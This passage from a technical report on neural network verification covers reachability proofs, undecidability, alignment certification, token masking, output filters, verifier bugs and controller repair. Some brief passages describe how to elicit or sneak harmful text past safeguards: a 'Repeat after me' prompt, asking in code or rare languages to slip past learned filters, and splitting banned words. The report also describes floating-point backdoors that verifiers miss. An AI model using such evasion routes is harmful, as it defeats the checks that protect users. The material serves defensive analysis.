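The function g(x) = x − 5 tanh(x) from the section on architecture shows the effect in one dimension. It reaches every real number, so the first output can be any number. If the first output is 4, the second is g(4), or about −1, so the pair (4, 10) is unreachable although each number is reachable on its own. In a transformer, the rest of the prompt also affects the second output, but the two outputs can't be more than C apart.

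Jiang and Haghtalab call this limitation "arguably reassuring" because it means that their surjectivity theorem doesn't extend to text generation. It is only slightly reassuring, because a real language model chooses a token and feeds that token's embedding back in, rather than its output vector. The bound therefore applies to the distance between b₂ and the embedding, not between b₂ and b₁.

Even if the model did feed the vector back, the bound would exclude some pairs of vectors but, in a common design, no pair of tokens that can each score highest. That design applies RMSNorm before an output layer without biases, so only a vector's direction determines which token scores highest. Any two vectors can therefore be shortened to length C/2 or less without changing their tokens, and they are then at most C apart. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that a model can fail to be surjective and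 still produce every harmful output, because the outputs it misses may all be harmless.

Many harmful texts are easy to elicit. The prompt "Repeat after me:" followed by the text will produce it, as long as the model complies and everything fits into its context. An attacker learns nothing new from such a prompt, so a query about dangerous knowledge should exclude prompts that contain the text. It should probably also exclude prompts that contain the text backwards or encoded, though it is hard to list every such disguise.

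### When no program can decide the question

If prompts can be any length, a search through them may never end. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformers that read a whole sequence of tokens and output a single number, as a spam filter might. They ask whether any sequence makes that number equal 1. Because the network produces its output in one run, this is closer to a question about the next token than to one about generated text.

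Their first theorem shows that the problem is *undecidable*, which means no program can answer it correctly for every such transformer, however long it runs. The proof uses a kind of tiling puzzle for which no program can always determine whether a solution exists. It translates each puzzle into a transformer that accepts exactly the sequences that encode a solution. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, sequences of unlimited length, and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits in the calculations grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

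A fixed limit on the length makes the problem decidable, because a program can try every sequence. The problem is then NP-complete if the running time is measured against the limit. It looks harder if the time is measured against the number of digits in the limit, which is only seven for a million tokens. By this measure it is complete for NEXPTIME, a class that includes problems with no fast general method, even if NP-complete problems turn out to have one.

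The problem is also decidable for prompts of any length if the transformer uses a fixed number of bits for every calculation. The transformer can then distinguish only a limited number of positions, so the information about position has to repeat. Sälzer and colleagues compare the effect to a limit on the prompt's length. But the problem can still be NEXPTIME-hard, so an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish may take too long to be practical.

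Deployed language models have a fixed context length and fixed-width arithmetic, so the undecidability theorems don't apply to them. If the length of the generated text is also limited and the decoding is deterministic, a program could in finite time answer any question about which texts a model can generate.

### Whether alignment is impossible to certify

An AI system is *aligned* if it does what people intend it to do. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, represents alignment as a score that depends only on the system's outputs. The paper gives two separate arguments that no procedure can certify alignment over an unlimited set of inputs and be sound, complete and fast at the same time.

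One reason is that exact verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Agarwal acknowledges that language models with a fixed context length and finite precision are not in the undecidable class, so the remaining obstacle is NP-hardness. As with ReLU networks, NP-hardness doesn't rule out a proof about one particular model.

The other, statistical reason is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those two values, so tests outside that gap can't tell them apart.

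The proof covers only procedures that learn about a system from its answers, but a verifier can also read the weights θ, as most of the methods in this report do. Interval arithmetic, for instance, covers infinitely many inputs in one calculation. If NP-complete problems had fast solutions, a verifier that read the weights could also decide ReLU queries over an infinite input set quickly, soundly and completely. Agarwal claims that the statistical limit would remain even then, but this can be true only for verifiers restricted to testing.

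The statistical argument also assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system agree on all of them. This fails when prompts are bounded in length, because the set of all prompts is then finite, and two systems that agree on every prompt have the same behaviour and so the same score. The argument then shows only the familiar limit of testing, that results on some prompts don't settle how a system behaves on the rest.

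Agarwal illustrates the theorem with a network of 32 ReLUs trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval arithmetic proved this for regions covering up to 49% of the square but failed on the whole square. This failure is not evidence for the statistical limit. The network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so the property may be false somewhere in the square. If it is true, the bounds were too loose, and an exact verifier should easily prove it for a network with only 32 ReLUs.

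The paper's premises therefore don't rule out a proof about one fixed model with bounded prompts. A more immediate obstacle for behaviour described in words is that a verifier needs a precise output pattern, and nobody has a formula for "harmful". A second model could classify the texts, but the proof would then be about what that model classifies as harmful, just as the proof about the Audi network depended on what a small network classified as a right-hand bend.

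### Making an output impossible by construction

Some outputs are easy to rule out without analysing the network. The decoding program can *mask* a token by setting its logit to minus infinity before the softmax. The token's probability is then exactly zero, so neither greedy decoding nor sampling can choose it. This holds for every prompt and all weights, as long as at least one token is left unmasked.

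Masking the token for "poison" doesn't stop the model from writing the word, because it can still write "poi" and then "son", or spell the word letter by letter. To ban the word itself, the program has to check the text so far and mask every token that would complete the word, such as tokens that begin with "son" after "poi" or with "n" after "poiso". It also always masks tokens that contain the whole word. No prompt can then make the model write "poison".

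The ban is easy to prove because it depends only on a few lines of code, but it applies only to that exact string. The model can still write "toxin", use another language or put a hyphen in the middle. It also can no longer write "poisonous mushrooms", which may be a required output if people ask the system what is safe to eat.

### Training and filtering

Developers mostly try to prevent harmful outputs by training the model to refuse. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that this is not enough on its own, because their surjectivity theorem holds for any weights. They therefore argue for adding filters that check the text after the model generates it.

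But the theorem doesn't cover prompts. With greedy decoding, training can make a text unreachable from any prompt. An extreme example is a network trained to answer every prompt with "No". For a useful model, though, nobody can prove that training has made a text unreachable. If the program samples from the full distribution instead, training can't make any text unreachable in exact arithmetic.

A filter can make certain outputs impossible for the system as a whole. If every output passes through the filter, and the program replaces each rejected text with a refusal that the filter accepts, no rejected text reaches the user. When the filter is a fixed rule, such as a list of banned strings, the rule also defines exactly which texts the filter makes impossible.

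Many filters are neural networks trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. Such a filter guarantees only that the user never sees text it classifies as harmful. Harmful text that the filter misses can still reach the user if the model can generate it, and an attacker can look for such text by asking for the answer in code or in a language that was rare in the filter's training data. A low error rate on test examples doesn't rule this out.

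A learned filter is easier to check than a chatbot because it gives one answer per text instead of generating text. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of checking whether a spam filter accepts any message that contains all of a given set of warning signs. If message length is limited, this is a precise query with a finite set of inputs. A proof that the filter accepts no such message would apply only to messages with all of those signs, and not to other harmful messages.

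## Checking that the proof is right and covers the deployed system

A proof that an output is unreachable is useful only if it is correct and describes the system people run. A "reachable" verdict is easy to check by running the system on the witness, the input claimed to produce the output, but some witnesses fail this test. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated queries from the verifier competition into C code. For 2 of the 208 queries with known witnesses, none of the witnesses still worked after translation.

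When a verifier reports that an output is unreachable, it gives no input that the user can run to check the result. The user must either trust the verifier, which is a complicated program written for speed, or have it output a proof that a simpler program can check.

### Verifiers that report false proofs

If one verifier reports a proof and the others time out, nobody can easily tell whether the proof is right. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every query about a set of image transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

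Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test queries with known answers. They trained 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 inputs each, to give a wrong answer at chosen inputs and the right answer everywhere nearby. The training aimed to make each wrong answer wrong by only a tiny margin, because a clear mistake would be easier to find. It also penalised any other mistakes that a gradient search could find. They then ran much stronger searches, with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept the 206 chosen inputs that these searches missed. Each of these inputs is a witness, so a verifier is wrong if it claims to have proved the corresponding query.

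Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported up to ten about two networks with average-pooling layers, which average the values in small windows of an image. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of 30 queries about three other networks. The 2024 version of Marabou and the fourth verifier, PyRAT, reported none, though neither could handle the transformers. No verifier reported a false proof for the ordinary fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

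α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they calculate bounds with the same software package, auto_LiRPA. The package assumed that neighbouring windows sit exactly side by side, and when they didn't, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed this, and both verifiers use the corrected version. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it works with the commercial solver Gurobi, but they had not found the exact cause.

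A verifier can pass these tests and still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them discard a random share of the branches in their search. On the four networks in this experiment, the tests caught no errors until that share reached 38% to 45%.

Once a query exposes a bug in a verifier, the developers still have to find it, which is hard when the network has thousands of units. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates part of this work. It takes a query on which two verifiers disagree and runs the network on the claimed witness to see which is wrong. It then simplifies the network step by step, replacing ReLUs with straight lines and merging units, and keeps each change only if the disagreement remains. On 13 disagreements among four verifiers from the 2021 competition (Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum), it shrank the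 networks by 95% to 99%, in one case from 9,326 units to 12.

The method starts from a disagreement between verifiers, so it usually needs a second verifier that gives the right answer. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on the pooling bug, so comparing only those two would not have started the method. Agreement between verifiers is therefore stronger evidence when they share little code.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

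Most verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Suppose a unit adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the output pattern is "above 0.6". The exact sum is 0.6, so the pattern is unreachable. But in the common 64-bit number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, which matches the pattern, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order of additions in a real network can depend on the processor, the software and how many inputs the network handles at once.

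Rounding can also break a property that clearly holds for the mathematical function. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. The program can therefore give a smaller output for a larger input, which a proof about the mathematical function would rule out.

Errors this small usually matter only near a threshold, but a malicious designer can amplify them. In the 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added units that compute such sums to a classifier of handwritten digits. The result determines whether the classifier works normally or gives wrong answers. One network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit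 arithmetic. Another network's behaviour depends on the order of additions. On the same graphics processor and software, it labelled 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten but 0.11% one at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on these networks. None reliably detected the backdoor that depends on precision or the hardest of the three that depend on order, and four also missed the second hardest. All eight detected the easiest, but that network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so an ordinary sound verifier should detect it. Most of the missed backdoors do not exist in the exact network, so the verifiers' proofs about that network could be correct and still not protect someone running the rounded one.

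Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic can miss the rounded result that the deployed network computes. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic covers this result if it uses the same number format and order of operations as the network. When the order varies from run to run, they know of no verifier that covers every possible result.

Another approach is to verify the program that computes the network. Manino and colleagues collected 912 C programs, each containing part or all of a network and a property they expected to hold or fail. They ran eight general software verifiers, which reason about rounded arithmetic bit by bit, for up to 15 minutes per program. On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of the programs, wrong answers for 3%, and no answer for the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues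 help develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but PeSCo reported ten faulty programs as safe, which is the more dangerous error for someone relying on an unreachability proof. The tools also performed poorly on larger networks. They answered an average of 3% of the queries about control networks with a few hundred units, and none about a similar group of networks that predict how physical systems move.

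An earlier version of this benchmark led developers to fix many errors before the 2024 software verification competition. For example, ESBMC's wrong answers on the current set fell from 295 to zero. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version answered 231 queries correctly and ten wrongly, and the 2026 version answered 114 correctly and none wrongly.

### Leaving a safety margin

A proof about exact numbers can cover a rounded network if it allows for the rounding error. If the deployed outputs always stay within some distance δ of the exact ones, it is enough to widen every limit in the output pattern by δ and prove that the exact network cannot reach the wider pattern. In the small example network, y = |z|, and the pattern is "y at least 0.9 and z between −0.5 and 0.5". With δ = 0.1, the wider pattern is "y at least 0.8 and z between −0.6 and 0.6", which is still impossible. The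 proof works for any δ below 0.2.

The value of δ has to be a proven limit, since the largest difference in a set of tests may miss a rare case. A textbook formula gives a limit for sums. If a program adds n numbers in any order, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × S,

where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the 32-bit format. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006. For the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the limit is about 4, so a verifier that allowed for it would have to consider both results, 0 and 1. The drawback is that these limits grow as later layers multiply the errors, and in a deep network they may become too wide to prove anything.

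The formula also assumes that the program performs the same additions, though perhaps in a different order. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that software may merge layers or change how it computes a convolution while the network is running. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't record the order of operations. Anyone relying on a proof should therefore keep these choices constant and check the compiled version.

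*Quantisation*, which stores weights and other values with fewer bits, changes the network much more than ordinary rounding does. A proof about the original network carries over only if its margin covers the resulting change in output for every allowed input. Otherwise the verifier has to check the quantised network from scratch. Checking it directly can have an advantage, because quantised networks often use whole numbers, and adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as none becomes too large to store. Cordeiro and colleagues list several verification methods designed for such networks, but the leading verifiers work with real numbers.

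### Certificates that a simpler program can check

A user doesn't have to trust a verifier that supplies a *certificate*, a record of the proof that another program can check. Certificates are simple for linear inequalities. By Farkas's lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying each by a suitable non-negative number and adding the results gives a contradiction, such as −0.1 ≥ 0.

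The mixed-integer programme for the example network split the problem into two branches. In the branch where h₁ is active, h₁ = x. The state of h₂ is not yet fixed, so d₂ can be anything from 0 to 1. Four inequalities are enough to derive the contradiction.

| Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x + h₂ − 0.9 ≥ 0 | y must be at least 0.9 | 1.5 |
| h₂ − x + 0.5 ≥ 0 | z must be at most 0.5 | 0.5 |
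| d₂ − h₂ ≥ 0 | upper limit on h₂ | 1 |
| 1 − x − d₂ − h₂ ≥ 0 | upper limit on h₂ | 1 |

Multiplying and adding cancels x, h₂ and d₂, leaving −0.1 ≥ 0. In the other branch, h₁ = 0, so y = h₂ and z = −h₂. The pattern then requires h₂ − 0.9 ≥ 0 and 0.5 − h₂ ≥ 0, which add up to −0.4 ≥ 0.

The complete certificate consists of these multipliers and the split. A *proof checker* confirms that no multiplier is negative, that each sum is a contradiction and that the two branches cover every case. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. It would detect a branch that the verifier had skipped, the kind of bug that Zhou and colleagues' tests could miss.

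The proof can still work if the multipliers are slightly wrong. If rounding had turned 1.5 into 1.499, the sum for the first branch would be −0.001x − 0.001h₂ − 0.0991 ≥ 0. Since x is at least −1 and h₂ is at least 0, the left-hand side is at most −0.0981, so the contradiction still holds. A verifier can therefore search with fast, rounded arithmetic, while the checker does the exact calculation.

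Long proofs need large certificates, because every branch that ends in a contradiction has its own multipliers. Reluplex's proofs about distant aircraft took an average of 37,000 splits per network, so the certificate for each network would contain tens of thousands of sets of multipliers.

Marabou can produce such certificates for several types of unit made of straight-line pieces, including ReLUs. Its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic, so it could make numerical errors of its own. Researchers have also written a checker in Imandra, a language that lets them prove the checker itself correct. This checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. In their 2025 comparison of tools, α,β-CROWN, the competition's leading verifier, did not produce certificates, so its users had to rely on testing and on agreement with other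 tools.

A certificate also applies to the network only if the inequalities describe that network correctly. If the verifier and the checker both misread a pooling layer as auto_LiRPA did, the certificate would be valid for a different network. This is a realistic risk because, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, the ONNX documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without a mathematical definition. A certificate for exact arithmetic also needs a safety margin before it covers a network that runs with rounding.

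### Proofs about a model and claims about the world

Researchers disagree about how much proofs can contribute to the safety of AI systems in the physical world. Some want to build machines with provable limits, such as DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens or computer chips that stop working outside an approved area. Critics object that a proof applies only to symbols and rules, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for a human body or a society. They point out that engineers can prove a Mars lander's software is free of certain bugs, but that this doesn't prove the craft will land safely. A buyer would also need some way to know that the machine they receive matches the one in the proof.

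Supporters reply that engineers already have good formal models of circuits, materials and chemical processes. They propose to design new machines so that verification is feasible, rather than verify every existing one, and they expect AI to make writing proofs much less work.

Whether a claim can be proved depends largely on how ambitious it is. "This machine rejects every sequence on a fixed list" is about a program and some hardware, and careful design could make it provable. Proving "This machine never produces anything harmful" would require a formula for harm and a prediction of what each sequence does in a living body, and making proofs easier to compute would not supply either. Most unreachability checks concern the first kind of claim, but people may read the results as the second kind.

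Cordeiro and colleagues divide the task into three steps: prove a property of the network, show that it implies a property of the network together with its input and output processing, and show that this second property implies the desired property of the whole system. Most verifiers handle only the first step, so the rest of the system can still undermine the result.

**Sensors.** If the input set contains every possible image, a proof that an output is unreachable still holds when the lens is dirty, because the set includes the dirty image. But if the input set describes a situation, such as "the road bends right", the proof also depends on how the camera turns that situation into numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy when researchers tested an entire image recognition system, including camera noise and image processing.

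**Later training.** A proof applies to one set of weights, and even slight fine-tuning changes those weights. In the example network, z = h₁ − h₂. If further training changed this to z = h₁ − 0.5h₂, the input x = −0.95 would give y = 0.95 and z = −0.475, which matches the pattern that was proved unreachable.

A language model that can't write a certain word may be able to write a short program that joins two halves of the word and prints it. Banning the word from the model's own text doesn't cover what the program prints, so the filter also has to check the output of tools.

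A controller's output changes the state of the vehicle or machine, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. A proof about one step therefore applies to a whole run only if every state along the way is in the set of inputs that the proof covers. One way to guarantee this is to prove that every state in the set leads to a next state that is also in the set, so that a system that starts there stays there however long it runs.

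### Why feedback makes the general problem undecidable

No program can decide, for every neural network controller and environment, whether the loop they form will ever reach a given state. In exact arithmetic, this is true even if the environment only feeds the network's output back as its next input.

The proof uses a very simple kind of computer, with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and choose its next instruction based on whether a counter is zero. Given suitable instructions, it can carry out any computation, though very slowly. Its state consists of three numbers, which are the number of the current instruction and the values of the two counters.

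A ReLU network can compute the computer's next state from its current one. The only difficult part is testing whether a counter c is zero. The expression c − ReLU(c − 1) does this, because it equals 0 when c is 0 and 1 when c is a positive whole number. Repeatedly feeding the network's output back as its input therefore runs the computer. If a verifier could always decide whether this loop reaches the "stop" instruction, it could decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

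The result doesn't apply when the number of steps is limited, because a verifier can then treat the loop as one long network, as Kotha and colleagues did with ten steps. It also doesn't apply to a digital simulation with a fixed number of bits, which has finitely many states. A verifier can still prove a property of a particular controller, for example by finding a set of states that the system never leaves, but no method is guaranteed to find such a proof, or a witness, for every controller.

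### What to ask about a claimed proof

- What are the exact input set and output pattern, and how do they relate to the situation and the event that matter?
- Does the proof cover the final network, after fine-tuning, quantisation and compilation?
- Does the proof cover rounded arithmetic? If not, what is the safety margin, and who has proved that it is large enough?
- Which verifier produced the proof, and has an independent program checked a certificate?
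- What happens to the data before it enters the network and after it leaves, and does the proof include those steps?
- Can an output influence later inputs, and if so, how many steps does the proof cover?
- Which changes to the system would require a new proof, and who is responsible for noticing them?

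## From a verdict to a fault and a repair

Once a verdict has held up, the next step depends on whether the network was supposed to be able to produce the output.

| | Reachable, with a witness | Unreachable, with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | A fault if the witness is realistic. Run it on the deployed system, then retrain the network or block the output. | The desired result. Keep the query and rerun it after every change. |
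| Required output | The desired result if the witness is realistic. Inspect it before relying on it. | A fault in the network, the surrounding code or the query. Find out which constraints conflict. |

If the verdict is "unknown", there is nothing to repair yet, and the next step is a longer search, tighter bounds or a smaller input set. Some outputs that a network can never produce are not worth repairing. A few of the Helsinki translation models, for example, have tokens that can never score highest, but they can spell the same words with other tokens.

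If a forbidden output is reachable, an engineer can trace the witness (the input that produces it) through the network and add it to the training data. If a required output is unreachable, there is no witness to study, so the engineer has to look for the cause in the constraints.

### How a network loses an output it needs

If a ReLU is inactive for every training example, the gradient for its weights is zero, so more training on the same data may never activate it. An output that depends only on such units always equals its bias. Bounds on a unit's input can show whether the unit is inactive over the whole input set.

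Other units have a maximum output. A sigmoid unit, for example, always outputs between 0 and 1, so an output equal to 0.1 plus 0.2 times the sum of three sigmoid units can't exceed 0.7. A program that clips steering commands at 20 degrees likewise rules out any sharper turn. A wrong bias can also make a score unreachable. In the earlier example with four classes, class 4 could win with a bias of 1 but not with a bias of 0.

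Missing training examples have a less clear-cut effect. If the training data contain no stop signs, training lowers the stop-sign score on every image, much as it lowers the scores of tokens absent from a language model's training data. The stop-sign class may still score highest on some strange image, so the check should cover only realistic images.

Sometimes the fault is in the code around the network. An error in the *label map*, the table that links output numbers to names, can make the program report a stop sign as something else even when the network classifies it correctly. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found a similar problem in a set of networks for simulated driving. The action called "brake" lowered the target speed by 5 metres per second. If the car was driving at 10 and the target was 20, "braking" set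 the target to 15, so the car accelerated.

They also warn about a setting in the simulator that takes the lowest and highest acceleration. If a user enters a list of actions instead, the simulator spaces the actions evenly between the first two entries. With the list −5, 0 and 5, the three actions would become −5, −2.5 and 0, and the car could never speed up.

Wrong input scaling can have the same effect. If a program divided the small example network's input by 255, as many programs do with pixel values, y could never exceed 0.004.

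### Finding the constraints that conflict

The small network has hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and outputs y = h₁ + h₂ and z = h₁ − h₂. Suppose it is required to produce y of at least 0.9 and z between −0.5 and 0.5 for some x in [−1, 1]. The exact check has already proved that it can't.

An engineer should first check that the query is not *vacuous*, meaning impossible for any network to satisfy. A typing error such as "y at least 0.9 and at most 0.5" would produce a false alarm. Here x = 0 satisfies the input limits, and y = 0.9 with z = 0 satisfies the output limits, so the query is not vacuous. This check is even more important for forbidden outputs, because a vacuous query then returns the desired result.

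The next step is to widen the input set. If the pattern becomes reachable, the witness shows which input had to leave its range, and this may point to a scaling error. In the example, y = |z| for every real x, so the pattern is unreachable even without limits on x, and no change of input will fix the problem. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes whiRL 2.0, a verification tool that similarly lets the user disregard chosen inputs. If the output is still unreachable, the values of those inputs don't affect the result.

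The engineer can then drop the limits on the output one at a time. Without the lower limit on y, x = 0 is a witness. Without the upper limit on z, x = 0.95 is a witness, and without the lower limit on z, x = −0.95 is one. The conflict therefore involves all three limits.

whiRL 2.0 measures the size of the conflict with a binary search, repeatedly halving the range in which the verdict changes. In the example, the pattern is reachable if y must be at least 0, and unreachable if y must be at least 0.9. It is reachable at the midpoint, 0.45, but unreachable at 0.675 and then at 0.5625. The search converges on 0.5, so the required minimum of 0.9 is 0.4 too high.

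The engineer can find the part of the network responsible by starting with the output layer alone, letting its inputs take any value, and then adding the earlier layers one at a time until the pattern becomes unreachable. In the example, the output layer alone can produce the pattern, since h₁ = h₂ = 0.45 gives y = 0.9 and z = 0. Adding the ReLUs makes the pattern unreachable, so the conflict involves the hidden layer.

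The last step is to reduce the constraints to a *minimal unsat core*, a set of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one were removed. A simple way to find one is to remove each constraint in turn and rerun the query. If the pattern is still unreachable, the constraint stays out. If the pattern is reachable or the query returns "unknown", the constraint goes back in. This takes one query per constraint, and "unknown" results may leave the final set larger than necessary. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses minimal unsat cores to check compressed networks faster.

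If we take the sums in the output layer as given, the core of the example consists of the three output limits and the two ReLUs. The limits y ≥ 0.9 and z ≥ −0.5 together require h₁ ≥ 0.2, while y ≥ 0.9 and z ≤ 0.5 require h₂ ≥ 0.2. But h₁ is positive only when x is positive, and h₂ only when x is negative.

### Repairing the example and checking it again

One possible repair is to add a bias to y. A bias of 0.4 would close the gap exactly, but only x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 would then produce the pattern. With a bias of 0.5, the output becomes y = |x| + 0.5, and every x from 0.4 to 0.5 or from −0.5 to −0.4 is a witness. For instance, x = 0.45 gives y = 0.95 and z = 0.45.

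Now suppose that "y at least 1.2" is a forbidden output. It was unreachable before the repair because y never exceeded 1, but x = 0.8 now gives y = 1.3. A smaller bias doesn't solve this, because keeping y below 1.2 for every input requires a bias below 0.2, and the required pattern needs a bias of at least 0.4. The repair also makes some outputs unreachable. For example, "y at most 0.3" used to be reachable at x = 0.2, but now y is never below 0.5.

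Every repair therefore means rerunning all earlier checks, for required outputs as well as forbidden ones. If an old witness fails on the repaired network, another input may still produce the output, so the verifier has to search again. Old proofs still hold only if they had enough margin. The bias raises y by exactly 0.5, so the old maximum of 1 becomes 1.5. This proves that y still can't reach 1.6, but no longer rules out 1.2.

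Retraining usually invalidates every proof, which is a reason to run the checks during training as well as at the end. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) do this in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* for networks that control video streaming, wireless resources and Internet traffic. They track how well the networks satisfy the properties as training progresses.

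### Thousands of unsafe states in a highway controller

The highway study by Prebet and colleagues gives the most detailed account of going from a verdict to a repair. Because of the problem with the "brake" action, they trained a new network that could brake, hold its speed or accelerate directly. It learned by trial and error in highway-env, a widely used driving simulator, and drove in a single lane behind another car.

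The specification had to guarantee that the cars never collide, however long the trip. They obtained it with KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about moving systems. If both cars brake, the rear car must stop behind the front car with at least one car length L between their positions:

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B).

Here x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the rear car, and x₂ and v₂ are those of the front car. The rear car can always brake with a strength of at least b, and the front car never brakes harder than B. The network may let the rear car hold its speed or accelerate only if the inequality will still hold when the car can next react. At 30 metres per second with a reaction time of one second, for example, holding the speed takes 30 metres more room than braking at once. KeYmaera X proved that any controller that follows these rules will avoid a collision if it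 starts from a state that satisfies the inequality.

This reduces a question about an endless trip to one about a single decision: is there a state satisfying the inequality in which the network chooses an action the rules forbid? The verifier NCubeV found 14,917 regions of such states in 3.6 hours. When Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from representative states in these regions, they observed 538 crashes with the simulator's usual front car and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. Braking in time would have prevented all of these crashes.

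They traced the fault to the training. The simulated cars in front rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. The simulator also gave the network's own car its full braking power, which the specification did not guarantee. Finally, training seems to have started from only a narrow range of states.

To train a second network, they gave the front car a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision, and started 80% of the training runs from states that satisfied the inequality. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 units and assumed that the car could always brake at full strength. This network had no crashes in 1,000 tests with a braking front car. NCubeV then took 1.9 hours to find 11,059 regions where the network broke the rules. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes with the usual front car and 8,713 with a braking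 one.

In 181 and 40 of these cases respectively, the car crashed even when it braked, which the proof had ruled out. The simulator caused these crashes because it calculates motion in small time steps. With smaller steps, the car no longer crashed when it braked, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

The second network is better evidence that verification is useful. The first crashed in 996 of 1,000 ordinary tests with a braking front car, so anyone who tested it with a braking car would have found the fault without a verifier. The second did not crash in a thousand tests of the same kind, but that result is still consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.3%, and the verifier found the states that the tests had missed.

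The number of regions doesn't measure risk, because regions can be large or tiny and the car may rarely enter some of them. The two counts aren't comparable either, because the first check covered two cars and the second covered up to five. The explanation of the fault is plausible but not fully tested, since the second round of training changed several things at once. That round also didn't produce a network that passed the check.

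### Choosing and training networks with a verifier

A verifier can also help choose among networks that all did well in training. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, start from the idea that networks trained separately will tend to agree where they are right and disagree where they are wrong. They connect two networks to the same input and use the verifier to check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a given amount. A binary search on this amount gives the largest possible disagreement between the two. They then remove the quarter of the networks that disagree most with the others, and repeat the process with the rest.

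In one task, 16 networks had learned to balance a pole on a cart, but 11 did poorly on a longer, off-centre track. The method kept three networks, all of which did well. In every task, including Internet traffic control and simple arithmetic, it removed all the networks that did poorly, but it also removed some good ones. In the task of driving a car out of a valley, 12 of the 16 networks could handle the new conditions, and the method kept five.

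Amir and colleagues also replaced the verifier with cheaper methods. For the pole-balancing networks, a gradient search found the same maximum disagreement as the verifier for only 56 of 120 pairs, and using it, they kept some of the poor networks. Comparing each pair on 1,000 random inputs also led to mistakes in two tasks, but for the pole-balancing networks this method left the same three networks as the verifier.

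This comparison doesn't show how well testing would do given as much computing time as the verifier. Running 1,000 inputs takes very little time, whereas the pole-balancing task alone required 48,000 verifier queries. Amir and colleagues also identified the poor networks by running them in simulations of the new conditions, and anyone who can run those simulations can choose a network the same way. The verifier is more useful to someone who knows what range of inputs to expect but not how often each will occur.

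A fairer comparison is with work that uses violations as training data. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to recognise states from which a given controller will always stay safe. The network outputs a number V for each state and certifies the state as safe when V ≤ 0. It must not certify a state that is already unsafe, or a state that leads to an uncertified one. If neither error can occur, a system that starts in a certified state will stay safe.

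The usual way to train such a network is to train it on violations found by gradient search. Clement and colleagues instead label random states as violations or not, then use decision trees to find boxes in the state space where violations are common. They draw new states from these boxes and train on the ones that are violations. Both methods finish with the same exact verifier. Clement and colleagues tuned each method with the same budget and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the share of truly safe states that the final network certified, and the total time.

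| Task | Gradient search | Boxes of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9%, 219 s | 97.4%, 108 s |
| Wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle | 94.3%, 5,793 s | 94.6%, 1,287 s |
| Pole on a cart | 45.9%, 8,326 s | 45.0%, 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0%, 7,955 s | 69.9%, 1,732 s |
| Model racing car | no proof within 150 minutes | 61.6%, 1,729 s |

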